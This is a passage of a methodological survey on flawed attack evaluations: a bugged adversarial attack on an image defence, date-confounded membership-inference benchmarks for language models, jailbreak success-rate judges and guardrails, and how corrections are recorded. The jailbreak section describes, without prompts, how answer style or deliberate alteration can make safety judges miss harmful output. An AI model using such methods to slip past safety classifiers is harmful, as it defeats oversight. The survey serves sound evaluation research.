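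Fort's note came out before the corrected paper, so he was not relying on these numbers. He had run his own adaptive attack, kept within 8/255, and measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He also objected that the critics had attacked the wrong model. Theirs came from a public notebook he had written as a quick demonstration, while he had tested an ensemble of all 54 layers of a much larger network, which he called significantly stronger.

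The objection has some merit. Zhang and colleagues measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard attack, compared with 72% in the original paper, so they were probably testing a different model. Strictly, their 11% applies only to the model they attacked. On CIFAR-100, however, they measured 48% under the standard attack, the same as in the original paper. That result gives no sign that their CIFAR-100 model was weaker, although it comes from only 100 images and has a standard error of 5 points.

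Fort's own figure supports the defence less than it seems to. He called it preliminary and did not report how many images he used or how hard he had searched. Like any measured robust accuracy, it is only an upper bound. If the figure was a little over 20%, it supports the critics' main point, because the original paper had claimed 48% for a network of this type. Fort acknowledges that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to properly bounded attacks.

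The corrected paper removed the evidence for near-zero robustness, but it did not show that the defence's true robust accuracy is above zero. A stronger attack within the rules might bring the 14% down to 1%, though nobody has shown this yet.

### The house that looked like a road

Fort's note ends with a different argument, about the attacks that did succeed within the bound. Some of the altered pictures looked to him like the class the model had assigned. At a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024, he showed the audience two of them and a short list of classes to choose from. One was a picture of a house that the model now classified as a road, and most of the audience chose road too. The other was a picture of the sea that the model classified as a mountain, and the audience also chose mountain.

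If people also see a road, the model's answer is arguably correct, yet a benchmark that counts the picture as a successful attack penalises the model for it. Fort concludes that researchers may need to reconsider how they measure robustness, and in principle he is right. The formula for robust accuracy is valid only if no change within the bound alters what the picture shows. That condition fails completely at a bound of 0.5. It could also fail for a few blurry pictures at 8/255, because CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and many are hard to recognise even before an attack.

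Two pictures cannot show how often this happens. Fort writes that such cases were "not infrequent" but does not give a rate or say how he picked the two. A short list of options also makes agreement more likely, because people may choose "road" for a blurry shape without thinking that it looks much like one. The note does not report whether the audience recognised the unaltered house. If they would have struggled with the original, the attack did not change what they saw.

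A proper test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks, each in either its original or altered version, along with all hundred class names. It would also include pictures altered to fool an ordinary classifier, for comparison. To explain the whole drop on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%, changes of 8/255 would have to make people see a different class in about 34 of every 100 pictures. That seems very unlikely. A smaller share is possible, but recounting the results to allow for this would also raise the robust accuracy of other defences.

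Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already used the look of the attacks as evidence for their design, reporting that simple gradient-based attacks on their model produced images that people could recognise as the target class. This was among the more persuasive parts of the paper, because attacks on ordinary classifiers usually produce what looks like static. But the same paper reports that the multi-resolution method can turn ordinary pre-trained classifiers into image generators. If so, recognisable pictures may come from searching at several resolutions at once, and they are weak evidence that the model itself is robust.

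### What readers of the defence can find

The correction is easy to find in the critics' paper, which now opens with it, but harder to find for someone who starts from the defence. The defence appeared as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning, and ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists it under that workshop. The conference's page for the poster by Fort and Lakshminarayanan gives the original abstract, with 72% and 48%, and omits the attack, Fort's note and the corrected evaluation. Those figures are the highest anybody has reported for the defence, and the page gives no sign that anyone disputes them.

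An old copy of the critics' note is also still online, under its first title, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, on a site that converts arXiv papers into web pages. Readers can therefore find either the overclaimed defence or the overstated attack without its correction.

### A second script

After the error, the critics adopted a simple safeguard. Their attack now saves its adversarial examples to a file, and a separate script checks them. For a defence like this one, such a script has to do the following:

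1. Load the original test images directly from the dataset, without using anything that the attack program kept in memory.
2. Load the saved images and match each one with its original.
3. Compute the largest change to any colour value. If it exceeds $\varepsilon$ by more than a tiny rounding error, count the attack on that image as a failure.
4. Confirm that all values lie between 0 and 1.
5. Classify the saved images with an untouched copy of the defence, several times if the defence is random, and compare the answers with the true labels.

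The first and third steps would have exposed the bug. After four rounds, the script would have reported a largest change of about 30/255, when the limit was 8/255. The script can't repeat the attack program's mistake of using the wrong image as the original, because it isn't given the images from the rounds in between.

The fifth step, which Carlini had already taken in his 2020 recording, would not have been enough on its own. The oversized images would have passed it because they did fool the defence.

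A hundred CIFAR images take up only about 300 kilobytes when each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so authors can publish them with the paper for readers to check. Rounding to whole numbers cannot push an image over the bound, because the original values and the limit of 8 are also whole numbers. Rounding can occasionally make an adversarial example that barely worked stop fooling the model, which is another reason to classify the images after saving them.

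A checking script can still miss a mistake it shares with the attack. For example, the images will pass if the same person types the wrong bound into both programs. The script also can't detect understated results, so Fort's figure of more than 20% could pass every check and still be far too high.

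## Wrong attack results against language models

A bug let the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere break its own rules. An attack can also run as intended and still give a wrong result because the score measures something other than success. This problem is common in research on language models. Anyone can compare an image classifier's answer with the correct label, but outsiders rarely know which texts were in a language model's training data, and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

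### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Texts that were in it are called members, and all others are called non-members. With a reliable method, authors could show that a company had trained a model on their books, and researchers could check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

The simplest attack measures the model's loss on the text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a text is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence of membership, but it is weak evidence because a text full of common phrases also has a low loss. Other attacks try to correct for this. Min-K% Prob uses only the tokens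 with the lowest probabilities, and reference-based attacks subtract the loss of a second model on the same text.

Researchers usually report the AUC, which here is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Researchers also report the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, such as 5%. At that rate, guessing would find 5% of the members.

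Both measures assume that members and non-members come from the same distribution, as they do when someone shuffles a collection of documents and trains a model on half of it. Let $g$ be any score that depends on the text alone and not on the model. For a random member $m$ and a random non-member $n$ from the same distribution,

$$\Pr[g(m) > g(n)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[g(m) = g(n)] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

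The left-hand side is the AUC of $g$. If an attack reliably scores above 0.5 under these conditions, the extra information must come from the model.

Companies rarely disclose their training data, let alone a random portion they held back, so many researchers have chosen members and non-members by date. They take likely members from before the model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. The later texts can't have been in the training data, but they are also newer than the members.

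Suppose a researcher tests a model released in 2022 on 100 passages about events before 2017 and 100 about events in 2023. A short program searches each passage for dates and answers "member" unless it finds one from 2023 or later. It gets all 100 older passages right. Of the newer passages, 70 contain a date from 2023, and the program wrongly calls the other 30 members. For a rule that gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC is

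$$\frac{1 + \text{share of members flagged} - \text{share of non-members flagged}}{2} = \frac{1 + 1 - 0.3}{2} = 0.85 .$$

Without using the model, this program reached an AUC of 0.85, which would look strong in a published attack. It would give the same answers about a model trained on none of the 200 passages.

A real attack does use the model, but it can pick up the same difference. A model from 2022 assigns low probability to names and terms that first appeared in 2023, so its loss is higher on the newer passages. The attack then separates old texts from new ones, and the evaluation counts this as separating members from non-members.

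### How much the dates explain

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The Pile has separate training and test portions, so they could draw members and non-members from the same sources and period. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub.

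They then kept the Wikipedia members, which dated from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of the reference-based attack on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model and the attack were the same in both tests, so the change in non-members accounts for the increase.

Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier papers' experiments, so they called it inconclusive whether dates alone explained the higher scores. Two of them, Weijia Shi and Luke Zettlemoyer, had also helped create WikiMIA, the best-known benchmark that splits its texts by date. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini and co-authors concluded that attacks tested this way, including Min-K% Prob, distinguish texts by period rather than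 by membership.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, measured how well someone could do on such benchmarks without using a language model. They trained a classifier on 80% of each dataset, using only word counts and ignoring word order, and tested it on the rest. On WikiMIA its AUC was about 0.99, and the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA, a similar benchmark made from books, the AUC was 0.94, partly because the newer books use "did not" and "didn't" in different proportions from the older ones. Outside the Pile's random split, the AUC was lowest, at 0.60, on a set of scientific abstracts, which rarely mention dates. On seven kinds of text from that split, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, close to the theoretical value of 0.5.

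Some of the faulty datasets were their own. In an earlier paper, Meeus and several of the same co-authors had collected books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and matched the publication years of members and non-members to avoid this problem. The word counter still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text it adds to each book. After they cut the first and last 10% of every book, the AUC was still 0.89.

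Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared such model-free tests, which they call blind, with the best published attack on each of eight benchmarks. The blind test won every time. Six of the comparisons are:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
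| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Scientific papers from consecutive months | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last two differences are small, and Duan and colleagues built Temporal Wiki to demonstrate the problem, so it is unfair to count it as a failed benchmark. Most of the blind tests also learned from labelled examples of members and non-members, an advantage that many of the published attacks lacked. Das and colleagues' description of the attacks as "worse than chance" is therefore too harsh. But a simple date rule, with no training, also beat the best attack on WikiMIA, finding 52.3% of members at 5% false positives.

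An attack that scores lower than a blind test may still use some membership information from the model. An AUC of 0.8, for example, could come mostly from date differences between members and non-members, with a little from real membership information. The benchmark cannot separate the two, so the score is no evidence that the attack detects membership.

Narrowing the gap in dates helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The papers in the last row of the table come from February and March 2023, just before and after a training cut-off. Those from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for one conference's submissions, because GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline were both that month.

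Filtering a random split can also bias it. Many non-members share long phrases with the training data, so it is unclear whether they are really new. Duan and colleagues removed the non-members with the most overlap, and the attacks improved sharply, in one case from an AUC of 0.51 to 0.79. They warned that this selects unusual non-members and did not recommend it for benchmarks. Meeus and colleagues confirmed the concern with their word counter, which reached AUCs of up to 0.86 on the strictly filtered texts. Even on moderately filtered GitHub code, it scored 0.68, which may explain why GitHub was the exception in the original study.

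### The best paper at EMNLP 2024

In November 2024, months after these criticisms became public, EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, still gave a best paper award to a paper that relied on benchmarks split by date. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new attack and a Chinese-language benchmark, PatentMIA.

Their attack addresses a real weakness in Min-K% Prob. A text made of common words can have high probabilities throughout even if the model never encountered it in training. The new method therefore gives more weight to a high probability when the token is rare in general. If $p(x_i; M)$ is the model's probability for token $x_i$ and $p(x_i; D')$ is the token's frequency in a large public collection of text, the token's score is

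$$\alpha_i = -\,p(x_i; M)\,\log p(x_i; D').$$

Suppose the model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5. A token that makes up a hundredth of ordinary text scores $0.5 \times \ln 100 \approx 2.3$, while one that makes up a millionth scores about 6.9. The method caps each score at a chosen limit, then averages the scores from each token's first appearance in the text.

To build the PatentMIA benchmark, Weichao Zhang and colleagues took a random 512-word excerpt from each of 5,000 Chinese patents published before January 2023 and 5,000 with a priority date after 1 March 2024. They tested models released between those dates, so the later patents are certain non-members, but the earlier ones are only likely members because the companies had not disclosed their training data. The new attack had AUCs of 0.699 and 0.689 on two models, compared with 0.643 and 0.637 for Min-K% Prob. The paper's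 other two benchmarks, WikiMIA and BookMIA, also have a gap in dates between members and non-members, and the paper does not include this gap among the five limitations it lists.

Maini and Suri (2025) published a critique, *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, in the blog track of another conference, ICLR. Each had worked on one of the earlier warnings, Maini on *LLM Dataset Inference* and Suri on the study by Duan and colleagues. They ran two experiments with the new attack.

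In one, they drew members and non-members from the training and validation portions of the Pile's Wikipedia texts, so the two groups did not differ in date. In the other, they kept WikiMIA's non-members but replaced its members with older Wikipedia texts that the models had not trained on either. With no members in the test at all, a sound evaluation should give an AUC of 0.5. The results, next to the original ones on WikiMIA, are:

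| AUC of the new attack | Original result on WikiMIA | Random split | No members at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.698 | 0.542 | 0.667 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.766 | 0.600 | 0.637 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | – | 0.492 | 0.689 |

For Pythia-6.9B, the attack scored almost as well when the test set contained no members as it had in the original paper. On the random split, it barely beat the simple loss attack (0.526) and did worse than a reference-based attack (0.618). Most of its apparent success on Pythia therefore comes from something other than membership, and the published AUCs of around 0.7 are overstated.

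The critique is weaker on PatentMIA itself. Neither experiment used the patents or the two Chinese models, and Maini and Suri did not run a blind test on the patents. A University of Virginia research group wrote in a short notice of the critique that the experiments show that PatentMIA is a false measure of membership inference, but they show this only by analogy. The analogy is good, because the patents differ in date just as the Wikipedia pages do. Running a word counter on the 10,000 excerpts would measure the problem directly.

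The original tables also call for caution because the attack's score depends on the cap. Weichao Zhang and colleagues recommend a cap of 0.01 for practical use, but on BookMIA they used a cap of 10, which gave an AUC of 0.725, compared with 0.671 for the best rival. With the recommended cap, the AUC was 0.676, so almost all of the lead disappears. The paper mentions no separate data for choosing the cap, and the headline results for BookMIA and PatentMIA use the values that scored best on those benchmarks.

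The authors do not appear to have published a reply or correction. In February 2026, the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, showed the best paper award and no correction notice. Their idea of adjusting for common words may still be useful, but the critique shows that the published scores can't establish this. A fair test would compare the method with simpler ones on a random split, with enough texts to detect a small advantage.

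### Cleaner tests

Some researchers kept using WikiMIA after these critiques. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports results on it and on an updated version, and says in footnotes that both versions probably have the difference in dates. Disclosing this is better than omitting it, but the scores are still just as hard to interpret.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2026) is a better benchmark that uses the order in which a model receives its training data. Developers shuffle the data before training and sometimes save copies of the model along the way. If a researcher tests a copy saved partway through the first pass, the texts before that point are members and the texts after it are not yet members. Because the texts are in random order, the two groups have the same distribution.

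Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They first ran four kinds of blind test and got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. They then ran six published attacks, including Min-K% Prob, and got AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. None was significantly above 0.5. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the tests could have missed a small real effect, such as an AUC of 0.52, but not one near the 0.7 or 0.8 reported in earlier papers.

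The method works only for models whose developers release the training data, its exact order and intermediate copies of the model. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and did not test the attack from EMNLP. They also point out that an attack requiring much more computation, to train many reference models, can detect members of a language model's training data. Membership inference on these models is therefore possible in principle, though the less computationally demanding attacks that earlier papers praised mostly fail. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that even existing methods can work if the attacker tests many documents together, because the weak evidence from each document adds up.

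Unrealistic test conditions, like faulty benchmarks, can inflate membership inference results. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, re-tested a leading attack on classifiers of images and shopping records. Earlier evaluations had often targeted models that were overconfident on their training data and had set the attack's threshold using membership labels that a real attacker would not have. Without these advantages, the attack was much weaker.

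They also object to tests in which half the records are members, since members are usually a small part of the population. Suppose an attack flags 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half the records are members, about 95% of the flags are correct. That figure falls to 69% if 10% are members, and to 17% if 1% are. The attack's error rates are the same in all three cases, so a paper can report them correctly and still badly mislead a reader who takes the 95% as the reliability of an accusation in practice.

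### What counts as a harmful answer

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to answer them anyway, and its attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that produce a harmful answer. Researchers often have thousands of answers to sort, so they use an automatic judge to decide which are harmful. The judge may be a list of phrases to search for or another language model.

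The crudest judge checks each answer against a list of phrases. It counts the answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that", and as a success otherwise. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are standard refusals, 10 are refusals in unusual words, 25 are gibberish or too vague to use, and 15 would help someone do harm. This judge would report a success rate of 50%, although only 15% of the answers are harmful. A language model used as a judge can make similar mistakes if it counts answers as successes because they sound cooperative or repeat the topic of the request.

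Souly, Lu and colleagues documented this problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They tried to reproduce a published jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The model often seemed to comply, but its answers had little usable content. They then designed a score that gives no credit for a refusal and otherwise rewards an answer for being specific and convincing:

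$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. The formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but gets 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375$. A phrase list would count the same answer as a full success.

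Souly and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks made models worse at ordinary tasks. A jailbreak may therefore overcome a refusal and damage the answer at the same time, in which case a judge that checks only for refusals will overstate the attack. Averages of the new score are ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean that every answer was half useful or that half of them were fully useful, which are different risks.

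Judges also make mistakes in the other direction, missing harmful answers and so understating the attack result. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered answers to fool the judges, some judges called every harmful answer safe.

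The effect of a judge's errors depends on how common real successes are. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge recognises a share $s$ of the harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a true rate of 60% produces a measured rate of 58%, but a true rate of 5% produces 14%, almost three times the true rate. The same judge can therefore be accurate enough for most purposes when a defence is weak but misleading when it is strong. Researchers could solve the equation for $p$ if they knew $s$ and $f$, but both can change with the style of the answers, which differs between attacks. They would need people to check a sample of answers for each attack.

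Even with a perfect judge, success rates from different papers may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (2025) that many comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike quantities or use measurements with low validity. The number of attempts is a simple example. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who gets 50 attempts at each request will succeed at least once on

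$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of them. One paper could report 2% and another 64% for the same attack on the same model, and both would be right. The choice of requests matters too, because models refuse some kinds much more reliably than others. A table that copies success rates from several papers can therefore rank attacks or defences wrongly even if every number in it is correct.

### Whose refusal was it?

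Many deployed systems place a guardrail, a separate program that screens requests, in front of the language model. If the guardrail blocks a request, the user receives a fixed refusal message. If it lets the request through, the model may still refuse because of its own training. Most evaluations report only how often the whole system resisted an attack, so readers may credit the guardrail with refusals that came from the model.

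In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. The guardrail's message is always the same, so they could count its blocks by exact match and use a judge only for the model's own refusals. They sent 100 harmful requests at a time to two open models behind the same guardrail, in three settings:

| What the guardrail received | Blocks by the guardrail | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
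|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request's content | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The third setting can't occur in a deployed system, because the attacker never sends the undisguised request. It occurs in evaluations because the researchers have the original request and their code passes it to the defence. Haoyu Zhang and colleagues found the same structural problem in several released evaluation programs, including one that has only one field for the request and so can't record the attacker's version separately from the original. Attack success was 25–48% with the realistic input and 1% with the original request. The 1% figure understates the attack's success because giving the defence the original request breaks the threat model in the defender's favour.

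The same error made another defence seem to reduce attack success by 63 percentage points in the most extreme case, because the defence received the original requests. When it received only what an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

The guardrail's share of the refusals can also overstate the harm it prevents. Suppose a guardrail blocks 28 requests, 20 of which the model would have refused anyway. Its share includes all 28 refusals, but it prevented at most 8 harmful answers. Haoyu Zhang and colleagues recognise this and describe the share as a division of the refusals, not of the harm prevented. To measure the harm prevented, a researcher has to run the same requests with and without the guardrail.

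Their results show why the comparison matters. One model refused most harmful requests without a guardrail. Behind a guardrail that couldn't read the part of the input containing the request, it still refused 91 of 100, though the guardrail blocked none. Behind a guardrail that could read it, the system refused all 100, and the guardrail blocked 99 of them. The two systems looked almost equally safe because their total refusals were close. Another model answered most of the same requests when undefended, with an attack success rate of 60%. Two guardrails that couldn't read the request left the rate at 59% and 61%, while the one that could reduced it to 2%.

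The exact shares come from one guardrail and two fairly small models, so they may differ for others. The team's predictions did hold when tested on 20 further combinations that it had not yet examined. The counting method is also easy to apply to older work, because any group that saved its system's responses can count the fixed refusal messages and recalculate the split without running the models again.

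## Where corrections are recorded

After someone finds an error in an attack result, the error remains in the paper that reported the result. Someone still has to record it, ideally where the paper's readers will see it.

Suppose a paper reports that a defence keeps 60% robust accuracy, and a critic finds that a bug weakened the attack and the true figure is at most 5%. The authors can publish a correction, which replaces the 60% and names the bug. They can also ask for a withdrawal, which removes the text from the paper's main page. The publisher can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the finding. The critic can publish a refutation, a separate work that leaves the original unchanged.

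Authors sometimes correct a number without mentioning the error. New readers then get the right figure, but people who relied on the old one have no reason to look again.

The places where people record errors differ in who can post a notice, whether the authors must agree, whether readers of the original paper will see the notice, and whether it lasts.

### Replacing a paper on arXiv

Authors can replace a paper on arXiv, but under arXiv's policy *Submission Version Availability*, each public version "is considered a permanent part of the scientific record and may not be removed".

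Each replacement gets the next version number. A link to the paper's plain identifier opens the newest version, while a link ending in "v1" always opens the first. The page for an old version points to the newest one. Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) questioned the standard test behind the RobustBench leaderboard in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, which has four versions. The page for version 2 gives its date, November 2022, and the date of version 4, February 2024. The dates show that newer text exists, but not whether it corrects an error or fixes some typos.

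That information belongs in the comments field, a line of free text below the abstract. The field often holds only the paper's length. For *Ensemble everything everywhere*, it reads "34 pages, 25 figures, appendix". In *To replace an article*, arXiv advises authors to give the reason for a replacement there, because otherwise "readers will generally assume the worst". Its sample reasons are harmless, such as added references and a revised argument with unchanged results.

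A correction notice in arXiv's comments field can disappear when a paper is replaced. arXiv warns authors that they will lose the old comments unless they copy them into the new submission. If version 2 has the comment "corrects a bug in the attack" and version 3 has only "typos fixed", someone who opens version 3 won't see the notice about the bug.

Late corrections also get less publicity. arXiv sends subscribers a daily email of new and replaced papers, but to reduce noise it leaves out replacements after version 5. Authors who reach version 5 through minor edits and then find a serious bug can still post a correction, but the email won't list it.

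The safest place for a correction notice is the paper itself, because anyone who downloads or forwards the new PDF also gets the notice. When Zhang and colleagues corrected their attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, they added a paragraph above the abstract describing the bug and the size of the error.

Replacements can also confuse citations, because the title, author list and results may change while the identifier stays the same, as happened with that attack paper. Someone who cited the first version for a robust accuracy of 4% now sends readers to a paper that gives 11%. Writers can cite a particular arXiv version by adding its number to the identifier. Critics have a special reason to do this, since the authors they criticise may remove the disputed claim in a later version.

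### Withdrawing a paper from arXiv

arXiv does not accept an update as a reason for withdrawal, so authors who can repair a wrong number should post a replacement. Authors who no longer stand by a paper can withdraw it, but *Withdrawing an article*, arXiv's page of instructions, explains that public papers "cannot be completely removed".

To withdraw a paper from arXiv, its authors fill in a form with a specific reason, which arXiv publishes in the comments field. arXiv then creates a new version with no text to download and makes it the default view. The main page shows that the paper was withdrawn, who withdrew it and why. The earlier versions stay online in full, with a banner about the withdrawal on their pages.

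Keeping the old text is useful for research on attack results because a critic's description of a bug is much harder to check without the paper that contains it. But the banner is on the web page, so a reader who follows a direct link to the old PDF can miss it.

bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) describes a more visible system. bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, adds a "Withdrawn" watermark to the PDFs of all earlier versions. Since August 2023 it has also put "Withdrawn:" at the start of the title in the paper's metadata, so a database that copies the title copies the warning too. arXiv's instructions mention neither measure. Even bioRxiv cannot reach copies that people downloaded before the withdrawal.

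arXiv can also act without the authors. If a public paper violates its policies, arXiv may withdraw it or note the concern in the comments field. One example is Li's *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (2025), which appeared in September 2025. The page for its third version, dated 9 December 2025, names "arXiv Admin" as the party that withdrew it and offers no PDF. This power is unlikely to help with an honest mistake in an attack, because a wrong number is not in itself a violation.

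### What critics can post on arXiv

A critic cannot add anything to another author's arXiv page, but can post a separate paper, as Fort did when he described the bug in the attack on his defence. arXiv's moderators treat a full critical paper like any other submission.

For shorter criticisms, arXiv accepts what it calls "comments-on" papers, which need not be complete papers in their own right. *Policies for specific content types* sets out the rules:

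- The critic puts the original paper's arXiv identifier in the title or the comments field.
- The original authors may post a reply, which carries the identifier of the criticism.
- If the exchange continues, each side adds new versions of its comment or reply instead of posting new papers.
- Each critic may post only one comment on a given paper and has to raise any later points in new versions of it.

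These rules give both sides a permanent place to argue, and the critic doesn't need the authors' consent. But they only require the criticism to link to the original, so a reader who starts with the original has to search for criticism unless the authors post a replacement that mentions it.

### Copies that miss the correction

Other websites copy papers from arXiv and may not update their copies when the authors revise the originals. One of them, ar5iv, converts the papers into web pages. According to its website, it is not a live service and keeps only one version of each paper, and readers should use the main arXiv page when in doubt.

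Jie Zhang and colleagues corrected their attack paper on 4 February 2025. On 22 January 2026, ar5iv still had the first version, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, with the uncorrected numbers in the abstract and no notice of the bug or the correction. ar5iv has since updated its collection to include papers up to the end of July 2026, so it may have replaced this copy.

In a smaller example, Athalye and colleagues first wrote that they had examined "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018" and that 7 of 8 relied on gradient masking. The abstract on ICML's page for the paper gives 7 of 9 and limits the sample to defences that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker and had no mathematical guarantee. DeepAI, another site that copies abstracts, has kept the earlier text. Someone who quotes it will report a rate of 88% for all the accepted defences, when the final paper supports 78% for a narrower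 group.

Both copies were accurate when made, and neither site altered anything. But arXiv's link to the newest version is on arXiv's own pages, so copies of the text elsewhere don't include it. Authors can't prevent this, but if the first version has a clear date and version number, a careful reader can use them to check for a newer one.

### Public comments on OpenReview

On OpenReview, criticism can appear on the same page as the paper. Each conference decides who may comment, when comments close and whether authors may upload a revised paper. ICLR lets researchers comment publicly during review, according to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025).

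In 2024, Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein posted such a comment on Ensemble Everything Everywhere under the title "Robustness evaluation seems invalid". The first version of the attack paper by Jie Zhang and colleagues cites the comment for a similar attack, which also used a copy of the defence with CrossMax removed.

The comment therefore gave readers a second challenge to the defence, separate from the paper with the bug. The comment's three authors later joined the corrected paper as co-authors. That paper includes results from their evaluation, so the results now appear in an ordinary research paper as well as in a comment that few people would have cited.

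Comments do not bind the people who decide on a paper. Rylan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the position paper, posted a public comment alleging that a submission to ICLR 2025 suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the submission, but the conference overruled that decision and gave the paper a spotlight, a mark of distinction. Schaeffer and colleagues use this case to argue that comments have little weight. Since Schaeffer was a party to the dispute, his account can't show whether the conference ignored a good argument or considered it and disagreed. He and his co-authors acknowledge that each of their stories probably has two sides.

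A comment period that closes with the review also ends before many breaks appear. Athalye and colleagues posted their study on 1 February 2018, three months before ICLR met. One of the defences they broke was Buckman, Roy and colleagues' *Thermometer Encoding*, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. ICLR presented the paper despite the break. In June 2026, the conference's page for the poster, which is separate from OpenReview, still gave the original abstract, with the claim that the encoding "significantly increases the robustness of the network to adversarial examples".

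An old abstract is worth leaving unchanged because it records what the authors claimed at the time. A conference can still put a link to the break beside it.

### Conference proceedings

Researchers usually treat the version in a conference's proceedings as final. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for authors or trusted outsiders to attach a correction. They add that authors rarely withdraw an accepted paper voluntarily, even when they acknowledge a mistake.

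They attribute this partly to conferences changing their organising committees each year, while a journal has standing editors who can deal with a complaint about a paper from five years ago. TMLR, a journal that also reviews its papers on OpenReview, has such editors.

This account comes from researchers who are campaigning for a change. To support their claim that nobody can compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper, they cite the 2025 NeurIPS guides for reviewers and area chairs. Those guides cover choosing papers, so they are weak evidence about what the conference could do a year later. The account is also about machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Security conferences may differ, because IEEE and ACM, which publish the proceedings of many of them, both issue retraction notices.

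Retraction would suit a wrong attack result produced by a bug, as in the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' defence, because readers should not rely on the finding, whether or not the authors were careless. It would suit a paper less well if the evaluation was sound and someone invented a better attack two years later. Retraction would then punish the authors for the field's progress, while a link to the newer attack would give readers the information they need.

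Many papers appear both on arXiv and in conference proceedings, often under the same title. If the authors correct only the arXiv version, the two versions will have different numbers, and a cautious reader might trust the wrong one more because it appears under the conference's name.

### Code repositories, posters and blogs

Critics who don't want to wait for a publisher can use less formal channels. Carlini opened an issue, a public report of a problem, in DeepSec's code repository. He also presented a poster at the conference where Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, so the same audience could see both.

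The poster, Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, cites the repository issue for its finding that the FGSM code was faulty. The issue was next to the code, where the platform's users might notice it, and the poster gave others a stable text to cite. Carlini advised researchers not to evaluate defences with DeepSec until someone had confirmed that its remaining attacks and defences were correct. The poster could not enforce this advice or change the code, which its owners still controlled.

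An issue in the code repository is a useful way to report a bug to the authors, but is a poor choice as the only record of it. Someone who reads the paper and never runs the code will probably not see the issue, and the repository's owner can close or delete it.

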